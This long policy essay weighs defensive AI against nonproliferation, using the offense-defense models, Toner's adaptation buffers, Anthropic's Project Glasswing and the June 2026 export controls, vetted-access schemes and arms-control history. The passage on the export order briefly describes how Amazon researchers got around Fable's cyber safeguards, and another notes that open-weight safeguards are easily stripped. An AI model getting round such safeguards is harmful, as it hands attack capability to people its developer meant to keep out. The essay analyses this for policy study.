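The conflict between alignment research and limits on computing and research can be reduced. Speed limits interfere least with alignment research, but the ones companies have accepted so far provide very little extra time. A strict halt could provide far more, but it would need exemptions broad enough for researchers to test new methods on large models, and officials able to recognise capability research presented as safety work.

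## Does spreading defensive AI also spread the means of attack?

A slowdown would give hospitals, banks and governments more time to prepare for attacks that use AI. People on the defense-first route want that preparation to start whether or not anyone slows down. Supporters of nonproliferation worry that it will put dangerous tools into more hands. Their argument has three premises:

1. Good defence requires many people to have capable AI.
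2. AI that can protect people can also help someone attack them.
3. Developers can't give a tool to many people without giving it to some attackers.

If all three are true, spreading defence weakens nonproliferation. The third is hard to dispute for anything that millions of people can download. The first two are true of only some protections.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made the best-known case for the defense-first route in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called his approach *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc. Its supporters try to speed up technologies that make defending easier than attacking, such as air filtering, faster vaccines and secure chips in phones. Buterin's reasons are partly political. He thinks places that are easy to defend, such as mountainous Switzerland, can more easily stay free and democratic, while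 people who are easy to attack tend to end up ruled by whoever can protect them.

The idea of spreading defensive AI builds on *differential technological development*, a principle the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. He wanted to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. Even if nobody can stop a dangerous technology, people may be able to develop defenses against it first. A vaccine, for example, is far more useful if it is ready before an outbreak than after.

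Buterin added the condition that defences shouldn't concentrate power. Balvi, a fund his essay describes, pays for work against Covid and other airborne diseases and requires every project to be open source. Open-sourcing an air-quality sensor is harmless, but attackers can also use an open-source AI model. Under the defense-first route, a government could distribute protections without publishing how to make them, so that route need not conflict with nonproliferation as much as defensive acceleration can.

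Buterin admits that people will never sort technologies perfectly into defensive and offensive ones. He also takes seriously the objection that superintelligence might arrive before anyone has built the defences. In *d/acc* (2025), he suggests holding people legally responsible for harm from AI, including the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe. This would give owners a reason to secure their systems without requiring anyone to release a more capable model.

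If that wasn't enough, Buterin wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. For example, industrial AI chips could stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week. So his fallback for the defense-first route is a form of coordination.

### Separating the protection from the capability

A protection is *separable* if people can share it without also sharing a capability that attackers want.

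| Protection | What an attacker gains from a copy | Separability |
|---|---|---|
| Air filters and masks | Almost nothing | High |
| Stockpiled vaccines | Almost nothing | High |
| Finished software patches | Clues to a flaw, until users install the patch | High after installation |
| AI that finds software flaws | The ability to find flaws in other people's software | Low |
| General biological design models | Help with harmful designs as well as useful ones | Low |

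Protections that are safe to share are often made with tools that could also help attackers. A laboratory could use a biological design model to develop a vaccine, then distribute the vaccine without releasing the model. A browser company can search its own code with a powerful AI and send the patches to everyone who uses the browser. In both cases, a few organisations with capable AI protect millions of people who don't have it, so the first premise is false.

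The premise is much stronger when defenders have to use the tool themselves. A bank, for example, runs software that outsiders can't see, so nobody else can find and fix all its flaws. The bank could use a closed model on the developer's servers, where the developer can watch for misuse and cut off customers. Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos and restricted who could use it. Either way, the bank depends on the developer's permission, but attackers don't get a copy.

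Security patches can also help attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, reported that a freely available model had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Software companies can reduce this danger by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. But a hospital that takes months to install updates will still be exposed, and a faster supply of patches may give attackers more fixes to turn into attacks in the meantime.

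### When both sides get better tools

Even if attackers and defenders get the same tool, and its defensive uses can't be separated from its offensive ones, it may help one side more than the other. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models how ground invasions and searches for software flaws change as both sides invest more. In both models, the extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

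The software model is simple enough to work through. A system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defender finds and fixes *D* of them. The attacker can only use flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

Suppose there are 10 flaws and each side can find 2 without AI. The attacker then expects to have 2 × 8/10 = 1.6 usable flaws. The table shows what happens when one or both sides get an AI tool. All the numbers are invented.

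| Who has the tool | Tool finds 5 flaws | Tool finds 8 flaws | Tool finds 9 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only defenders | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Both sides | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Only attackers | 4.0 | 6.4 | 7.2 |

If the tool finds half the flaws, giving it to everyone makes the system less safe than it was without AI. At 8 flaws, the two effects cancel out, and at 9, everyone is better off sharing it. In every column, keeping the tool from attackers is safer than sharing it with everyone, which supports nonproliferation. But nonproliferation can backfire if rules keep the tool from hospitals while criminals have a stolen or downloaded copy. In that case, shown in the bottom row, the hospitals would be safer if everyone had the tool.

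The model assumes that chance determines which flaws each side finds, but copies of the same AI may tend to find the same ones. In the extreme case, a tool always finds the same 8 flaws, so defenders who use it first leave nothing for attackers with the same tool to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe agree that such overlap would favour defenders. The model also assumes that programmers add no new flaws. In practice, defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them, and only if people install the patches.

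More investment by both sides doesn't always favour defence in the end. It does if defenders can eventually cover every point of attack and full cover stops the attack, though defence could also gain the advantage in other ways. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship defending itself with missiles can achieve full cover. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its target, a ship that fires one at each of 10 incoming missiles will miss 2 on average. With 100 missiles on each side, it will miss 20. The ship can't fill the sky with interceptors, so scaling up both sides only helps the attacker.

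They leave attacks with pathogens for later research, but their reasoning suggests why people disagree about biological defence. A government that needs a separate vaccine for every possible pathogen is a bit like the ship, because it can't prepare every vaccine in advance. Clean indoor air comes closer to covering every point, because it works against many airborne pathogens at once, including unknown ones. Barnett and Scher's pessimism about biological defence is therefore more persuasive for vaccines against particular diseases than for air filtering, although filters do little against diseases that spread in other ways.

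### The case for keeping capabilities from spreading

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues for strict nonproliferation. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper is best known for its proposal that states deter each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage, but its nonproliferation plan is aimed at terrorists and other rogue actors. The plan has three parts:

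- **Compute security:** Governments track advanced chips so that they don't reach rogue actors.
- **Information security:** Developers protect the weights of models that people could use to cause mass harm.
- **AI safeguards:** Developers build in technical measures that make a model less likely to help with an attack.

The case for the plan is that a defender can do well on average and still suffer a catastrophe. In the software table, sharing a tool that finds 9 flaws helps, but the attacker still has about one working flaw on average. A company can usually recover from a break-in, but if the attack is a pandemic, one success may kill millions of people, and better defences elsewhere won't make up for that.

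Releasing model weights is also much harder to reverse than selling access to a model. The UK's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that a developer can't monitor or withdraw an open-weight model after release, and users can remove its safeguards. The safeguards of the recent open-weight models it tested posed little obstacle. If experts later discover that a released model is more dangerous than they thought, they can warn people, but copies will stay in circulation.

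### Toner's adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts most of this argument but rejects its conclusion. She agrees that advanced AI could make mass attacks easier, that some people would attempt them and that society isn't ready. But in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that trying to contain these capabilities indefinitely would require increasingly intrusive controls and still fail.

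Her argument depends on a distinction between the frontier and a fixed level of capability. Training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, so a government can track who is building the most powerful AI by watching a few enormous data centres. But a terrorist only needs a model good enough to help with a particular attack, and more people can afford one each year because matching last year's best model keeps getting cheaper.

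Toner compares this to a world in which people could make nuclear weapons from less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up suspecting anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made the related argument that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that doing so also blocks useful applications.

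Toner doesn't conclude that developers should release everything. She uses the term **adaptation buffer** for the delay between a capability's first appearance in frontier AI and its wide availability. During this time, society knows roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For cyberattacks, that could mean training power grid operators and building the newest AI into widely used security software. For pandemics, governments could stockpile protective equipment, monitor diseases better and screen orders for synthetic DNA. Toner isn't an expert in either field and offers these only as examples.

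Most of these defensive measures don't require giving anyone a powerful model. Governments can stockpile masks or train engineers, for example, and can begin before the dangerous model exists if they see it coming. Toner therefore wants better forecasts of dangerous capabilities, as well as some delay in releasing them. In early 2025, she already thought AI that helps novices make known pathogens was foreseeable enough that the time to prepare had begun.

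The two sides are closer than the title of Toner's essay suggests. She supports keeping new frontier models private for a while, and she finds that many advocates of nonproliferation want only a delay of a year or two. They still disagree about capabilities for which defence never catches up. A delay would only postpone those attacks, so Hendrycks and his co-authors would be right that society needs lasting limits. Toner could still be right that lasting limits won't hold. If both are right about some biological capability, neither plan is enough, and the remaining option would be to stop developers from creating it.

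Toner acknowledges part of this problem. She is pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years. Someone could also discover a technique that makes already-downloaded models much better at hacking, which would shorten the buffer without warning. She doesn't claim that adaptation would protect people from a superintelligence that escaped human control.

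### How long is the buffer in late 2026?

Once an open-weight model matches a dangerous closed model, anyone with enough computing power can use that capability, so the lag between the two shows roughly how long a buffer lasts. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best proprietary models and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a general lag of about 4.4 months in September.

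The lag in cyber capability seems to be somewhat longer. In July, AISI found that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based its estimate on Epoch AI's own index. The two groups used different tests, so the later figure doesn't show that the gap has grown again.

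The true gap could be wider. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, found that public tests understate it by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. A four-month lag on public tests might then be seven or eight months, though according to the analysis, the private tests may have used degraded versions of the open models.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't tune its setup to get the most out of them. Its simulated networks also had no defenders fighting back, and we can't infer from its results how long the buffer is for biology.

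Toner seems to be right that costs are falling. A long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that got about as far. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year. An attacker without a data centre may therefore have to wait slightly longer than the headline figures suggest.

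In six months, a software company can search its main products and fix many of the flaws it finds, but replacing old equipment in thousands of hospitals or building vaccine factories takes far longer. If governments wait for a dangerous model to appear before they start such projects, they will almost certainly finish after attackers have a similar model.

### What defenders can share

Much defensive work doesn't conflict with nonproliferation. Air filters, protective equipment, vaccine stockpiles and better-trained engineers protect people without giving attackers a useful capability. The defense-first route depends on spreading protection, which can often be done without spreading capable AI, so the conflict is avoidable in these cases. These measures also make nonproliferation less fragile, because a single leaked model would do less damage.

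Developers can reduce the conflict for tools that find software flaws. They can let defenders use a new model first, help them patch widely used software, and release the weights later or not at all. This gives defenders less privacy and independence than open weights would, and those without early access may be worse off. AISI notes that open-weight models let organisations keep their data to themselves and rely on a model that no provider can change or switch off.

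Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help defend itself in the attack involving OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive said that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article called this overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. One successful defence can't settle that disagreement, especially since a specialist AI company is much better prepared than most organisations.

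The harm from releasing an open-weight model depends on what attackers can already download. A model that only matches existing ones gives them little new, but one six months ahead of the others could use up the whole buffer for every capability it has. Developers could therefore release small models, or models that lag behind the open frontier, with far less risk than releasing a new leader. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it, so these decisions still rest mostly with the companies.

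The conflict is unavoidable when society can't yet withstand a mass-casualty attack and a defensive plan requires developers to publish the weights of a model that could help cause one. Developers can't control who downloads the weights or take them back. This applies most clearly to general biological design models, because defenders can share the vaccines and tests they create with these models instead of the models themselves.

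Spreading defensive AI does less harm to an agreement between frontier developers than to efforts to keep AI from terrorists. Toner thinks chip export controls can still limit how many organisations are able to train frontier models, even though they can't stop someone from running an older model on a few chips at home. An agreement to limit frontier training therefore doesn't have to cover everyone who has downloaded a security tool. That would change if downloaded models became good enough to help small groups build much more powerful ones.

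## What restricting access does to defenders

Rules that keep powerful AI from attackers can also keep it from their targets. A real case to examine arose in 2026, when Anthropic and then the US government restricted an AI model that was unusually good at finding software flaws.

### Why nonproliferation might make society fragile

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue against such restrictions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually and stay under human control, so they think the main dangers come from people who use it to hurt or exploit others. They want governments to build resilience, which is society's ability to keep working through a shock.

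Like Toner, they think nonproliferation will fail as AI gets cheaper to build. They also think it does harm while it works. If only a few models are on the market, many products will depend on the same one, and an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit them all. Computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows this way in the 2000s. A government that relies on containment may also neglect other protections, and then have little to fall back on when someone leaks a model's weights. Safety research suffers too, because only researchers at the few remaining developers have deep access to the models.

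Narayanan and Kapoor add that automated searches for software flaws tend to help defenders more than attackers. Their follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), cites fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. Fuzzers have long found far more bugs than any person could, and anyone could download them. They became standard defensive tools, partly because defenders can see more of their own systems than attackers can.

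The comparison with fuzzers is limited because a fuzzer usually finds a crash, and an expert then has to work out how to turn it into an attack. Anthropic's newest model could do both. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that earlier transitions were painful. For a while, 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites and search engines offline.

The journalist Derek Thompson objected that blocking some products may be justified because AI keeps acquiring dangerous abilities that even its developers didn't foresee. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that a block gains only a few months unless the government keeps extending its controls.

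They concede more about superintelligence. They think releasing models openly makes society more resilient to ordinary misuse but could make an uncontrollable AI more likely, and they call this tension "inescapable". Someone who expects superintelligence soon can therefore accept most of their reasoning and still support restrictions.

Kapoor and Narayanan's fragility argument is strongest against relying on nonproliferation alone. A government could instead use restrictions to gain time to adapt, which Toner calls an adaptation buffer. In the follow-up essay, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions might help in the short run, but they doubt that governments will use the time well. A president can restrict a company with one order, whereas protecting thousands of hospitals and schools takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies.

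### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. One flaw it found, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon, so it offered Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

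Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

On 2 June, Project Glasswing added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

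Anthropic reported in its May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software within about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. The update gave no total for the flaws partners had fixed, but it did give figures for Anthropic's own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Flaws of high or critical severity, by 22 May | Number |
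|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by human experts so far | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers, many of them volunteers, couldn't keep up with the reports. They needed two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. The number of patches was low partly because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public.

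But the backlog remained after those 90 days. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's records nearly five months after the launch. Of Anthropic's 26,153 findings of all severities, its public ledger listed 202 as fixed and its dashboard listed 421, both under 2%. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also found that Claude had overrated how dangerous the flaws were. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

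The security expert Bruce Schneier also distrusted Anthropic's data. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the launch "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. But the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks, which suggests that it had some abilities earlier models lacked.

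### Nineteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, which passed risky questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only Glasswing partners could use it.

Three days later, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model without a licence, even if they lived in the US or worked for Anthropic. Chow (2026) called this the first export control on specific AI models in the South China Morning Post article *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

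| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Over 100 approved US companies and some government agencies |
| 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, while Anthropic negotiated access for other partners |

In a letter to Anthropic, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use its models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

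The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models found the same flaws in the company's tests, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download. If so, taking Fable offline kept very little from a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic had an interest in restoring access, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) also said that the abilities in Amazon's report weren't new.

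Four members of Congress asked whether the Commerce Department had tested rival models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the order. Its organiser, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research" (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

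The signers argued that defenders urgently needed these models, but also that the models weren't uniquely good at finding flaws. Zack Korman, a co-founder of an AI security company, thought these claims contradicted each other (SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, 2026). He added that most defenders had never had access to Mythos. The objection is a good one, because if other models could do the same routine work, the order did little to stop attackers but also did little harm to most defenders, who could switch models.

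The shutdown still cut some people off from AI tools. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), a statement from a group that tests AI security, argued that independent and open-source developers relied on AI coding agents to patch flaws quickly, and that many of them weren't US citizens. SC Media UK reported that a legal start-up sued because its developers in Canada had lost access. Any foreign employees who worked on safety at Anthropic lost access to the models they were supposed to make safe. None of these accounts identifies an attack that succeeded because of the shutdown, so the damage to security is inferred from the loss of tools.

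When Fable returned, Anthropic had added a filter that stopped Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The order therefore left some defenders with a less useful tool even after the government lifted it.

### When does wider access fix more flaws?

Anthropic and the government both had to decide how many defenders to give access. Suppose a small group with a powerful model can fix 400 flaws a week, and attackers will have a similar model in 10 weeks. The group can fix 4,000 flaws in that time. If wider access doubles the rate to 800 a week but also helps attackers catch up in 4 weeks, defenders can fix only 3,200 flaws in the time they have.

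In general, a group that fixes *r* flaws a week during a head start of *T* weeks fixes *rT* in total. If wider access changes these figures to *r′* and *T′*, defenders fix more flaws only when

*r′*/*r* > *T*/*T′*

In this example, the head start shrinks by a factor of 2.5, so the repair rate has to grow by a larger factor, to over 1,000 a week. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Who has access | Fixes per week | Head start in weeks | Flaws fixed |
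|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 400 | 10 | 4,000 |
| Wider group | 800 | 4 | 3,200 |
| Wider group, but too few people to write patches | 500 | 4 | 2,000 |
| Wider group, with no help to attackers | 800 | 10 | 8,000 |

The case in the third row resembles what happened to open-source software under Project Glasswing. Mythos Preview found flaws much faster than volunteers could fix them, so having more people search the same code would mostly have added to the backlog of unfixed flaws.

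In May, Anthropic reported that business customers searching their own code had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker, publicly available model. They were faster than open-source projects largely because they didn't have to wait for a volunteer to fix the flaws. An AI developer can therefore raise the repair rate most by giving access to organisations that can fix what they find, and by paying for more help with open-source patches.

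Wider access shortens the head start only if it helps attackers, for example because someone steals the model or misuses an account. Other developers also limit the head start, whatever Anthropic does. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. If the head start ends when those models arrive, admitting additional trustworthy defenders doesn't shorten it, as in the last row.

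The calculation treats all flaws as equally important, although fixing one in a web browser protects far more people than fixing one in a small firm's payroll system. That is a good reason to give access to the makers of widely used software first, but the payroll system may then still have its flaws when the head start ends.

### Vetting defenders

Developers have options between secrecy and release. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposed *differential access* in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025). Under this approach, developers would promote tools that pose little danger, vet the users of riskier ones, and by default deny access to the most dangerous. Even when they denied access, they would try to get some of the benefit to defenders.

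OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme works on the same principle. OpenAI vets security researchers and organisations, then lets them use a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails to look for bugs and study malicious software. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) notes that the companies can also make money this way from models they consider too dangerous to release. Such programmes leave the companies to decide which security firms get the best tools.

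Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos gives the public most of a model's abilities and reserves the dangerous ones for vetted users. Defenders and attackers often make the same requests, so a filter that allowed every request that is probably harmless would miss more attacks. Anthropic's filters therefore block many such requests, including some from defenders without special access.

In August, Anthropic found a way to help some of these defenders without giving them direct access. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background and return only a suggested patch or an alert. Customers can't instruct the model to write an attack. Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. The products reduce the conflict more than any other approach here, but a list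 of flaws in someone else's code would still be useful to an attacker, so they have to check who owns the code.

In October, Anthropic opened its Mythos models to many more vetted users. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access.

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software and confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
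| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack code | Organisations | Two weeks |
| Specialized | High-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | None |

A volunteer who maintains an open-source project can now apply for access with an identity document and a paid account. In April, the same person would have had to belong to one of about 50 chosen organisations. But the six-month wait was nearly as long as the lag Barry estimated for open-weight models on cyber tasks. If that lag held for Mythos Preview, attackers could download a similar model at about the time ordinary defenders could apply for its successors.

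### Who is still left out?

Anthropic chose Project Glasswing's first partners because an attack on them would hurt a lot of people, which ruled out almost every small organisation. A village clinic can still benefit from the project through patches from Microsoft and Apple, but only if it has someone to install them. Kapoor and Narayanan call the project important but insufficient, and say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are badly defended.

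The October rules help small organisations less than they seem to. To get even the lowest level of access, an organisation has to confirm that it requires a second proof of identity at login and replaces its access keys at least every seven days. A clinic with no security staff is unlikely to meet these requirements or to have anyone who could use the model. It would gain more from a shared security service that uses Mythos on its behalf, which Anthropic allows with separate approval.

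Foreign defenders' access depends on American politics as well as on the companies. New Statesman (2026) describes a scenario called *Europe 2031*, in which countries get better or worse access depending on their alliance with the US. Britain is in the top group because of its intelligence partnership, and most European countries are in the second. The June order was at first harsher than this scenario, because it made no exception for allies.

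Some safety researchers outside the US have also lost early access to models. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) says that the UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, but that Anthropic didn't give it Mythos 5.1 before that model's launch in September, although similar American organisations got access. Anthropic's reason isn't publicly known, but one of the most experienced outside teams had no chance to find faults before the launch.

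Poorer countries have fewer ways to protest or to build an alternative. *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), from the British security think tank RUSI, raises the concern that restrictions will push developing economies towards open-weight models, especially Chinese ones. Huawei already markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. Greater demand for such models would weaken nonproliferation. A mid-sized country can protect itself somewhat by negotiating guaranteed access with the US government instead of relying on a contract with a company, as researchers at the University of Surrey recommend. The poorest countries have little to offer in such a negotiation.

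The harm from the June order was largely *avoidable*. The Commerce Department exempted approved organisations and their foreign employees two weeks after issuing it, so it could have planned those exemptions from the start. It could also have published its criteria and given Anthropic time to check who its users were. The wider conflict between restricting a dangerous model and equipping defenders is *reducible*. Vetting and finished patches bring much of the model's benefit to people who never use it, but some legitimate work still gets blocked, and defenders without money, staff or an ally in Washington wait longest.

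## Can better defences make rivals less secure?

A country that protects itself from attack can make its rivals feel less secure if their ability to hit back was what kept it from attacking them. This form of the security dilemma matters most when restraint depends on **mutual vulnerability**, in which each side holds back because the other could still do it unbearable harm. Other defences, such as a hospital patching its software, threaten nobody.

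### The treaty against missile defence

By the early 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Both were developing interceptors to shoot down incoming missiles. Interceptors were little use against a full attack, because the attacker could build more missiles, but they might stop the few that a country had left after losing most of its arsenal. They would therefore help either country most if it struck first.

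Suppose a country can intercept 11 missiles, and its first strike would destroy 90% of a rival's arsenal.

| | Rival with 20 missiles | Rival with 1,000 missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Rival attacks first | 9 get through | 989 get through |
| Rival retaliates after a first strike | 0 of 2 get through | 89 of 100 get through |

The shield can't protect its owner from a surprise attack, even by the small rival, but it can protect it from that rival's retaliation. With the shield in place, the small rival would need 120 missiles instead of 20 to be sure of landing one in retaliation. These numbers are illustrative, though stopping 11 missiles is a generous estimate for the American system of 2017, which had 44 interceptors and might have fired four at each missile.

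In the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, the US and the Soviet Union agreed to remain vulnerable to each other's missiles. They wrote in the preamble that limiting defences would help in "curbing the race in strategic offensive arms" and make nuclear war less likely. Each could defend two sites at first, and later only one. The Soviet Union chose Moscow, while the US briefly protected a site in North Dakota, according to *ABM Treaty*, a summary by PNND, a network of legislators who favour disarmament.

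Mutual vulnerability may also have helped rivals reach wider agreements. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes an argument that the superpowers could agree on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other. The Soviet Union had rejected an earlier American plan for international control of nuclear technology, apparently because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance.

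### Did leaving the treaty start an arms race?

President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the US would leave the ABM Treaty, and it left six months later. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records that workers broke ground on a missile defence site in Alaska within days of the withdrawal. Bush wanted protection from terrorists and from hostile states that had a few missiles, not from Russia.

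Russia's first response was mixed. It abandoned START II, a treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. But Vladimir Putin said the American withdrawal, though a mistake, didn't threaten Russia's security, and in May 2002 he and Bush agreed to cut their deployed warheads by about two thirds.

Putin gave a different account in March 2018, when he presented new weapons that included the heavy missile Sarmat, the hypersonic glider Avangard and a nuclear-powered cruise missile. In TASS's *Russia makes rapid headway in making new strategic weapons*, he says Russia had worked on such weapons since the US left the treaty. According to a Cato Institute analysis, he justified practically all the nuclear weapons in the speech as answers to American missile defence.

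This account is open to doubt. In the Los Angeles Times' *'Now you will listen'* (2018), the British defence analyst Malcolm Chalmers calls Putin's announcement "an election speech" and says each country had been able to overwhelm the other's defences for decades. Arms Control Association's *New Russian Weapons Raise Arms Race Fears* adds that it was unclear whether Russia had formal programmes for everything Putin described. Sarmat also replaces an ageing Soviet missile that Russia would have had to retire anyway. The Soviet Union began work on gliders like Avangard in the 1980s, when Ronald Reagan was planning a missile shield, so Avangard's history is stronger evidence against blaming the withdrawal than against blaming missile defence.

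China never joined the treaty but benefited from it. In 2002 it had only about 20 missiles that could reach the continental US, which put it close to the left-hand column of the table. In 2021, researchers found some 300 new missile silos in satellite images, and China tested a glider that went most of the way round the world before descending, a route that could avoid American radars. But this buildup came almost two decades after the US withdrawal. China also had to worry about accurate American conventional weapons and a possible war over Taiwan, and its government explains little about its nuclear plans.

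The weapons' designs are better evidence than the speeches, because a country has little reason to pay for a missile that manoeuvres or takes an indirect route unless it expects someone to try to shoot the missile down. American defences therefore probably influenced what kinds of weapons Russia and China built, but it is much less clear that they determined how many.

### Why biodefence arouses suspicion

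Defensive biological research is harder to distinguish from weapons work than an interceptor is from a warhead. Scientists who want to protect people from a pathogen may have to grow it, study how it spreads through the air and find out which drugs it can resist, and a weapons programme needs the same knowledge.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. The legality of an experiment can therefore depend on its purpose, which the convention has no inspectors to check. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the US, recalled believing that the Americans were cheating too.

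In September 2001, the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts and planned to produce a strain of anthrax that might defeat vaccines. Officials said they needed to understand the threat. That may well have been true, but Americans would be unlikely to have accepted the same explanation from Russia. That summer, the US had rejected a proposed inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because inspectors might expose its biodefence secrets.

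Inspections would provide only limited reassurance. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same fermenters, and a country can grow a dangerous stock from a small sample when it wants one, so inspectors who find no stockpile cannot rule out a weapons programme. Rivals can also misrepresent defensive work as weapons development. In 2022, Russia alleged that American-funded public health laboratories in Ukraine were developing biological weapons and asked the UN Security Council to investigate, but only China voted with it.

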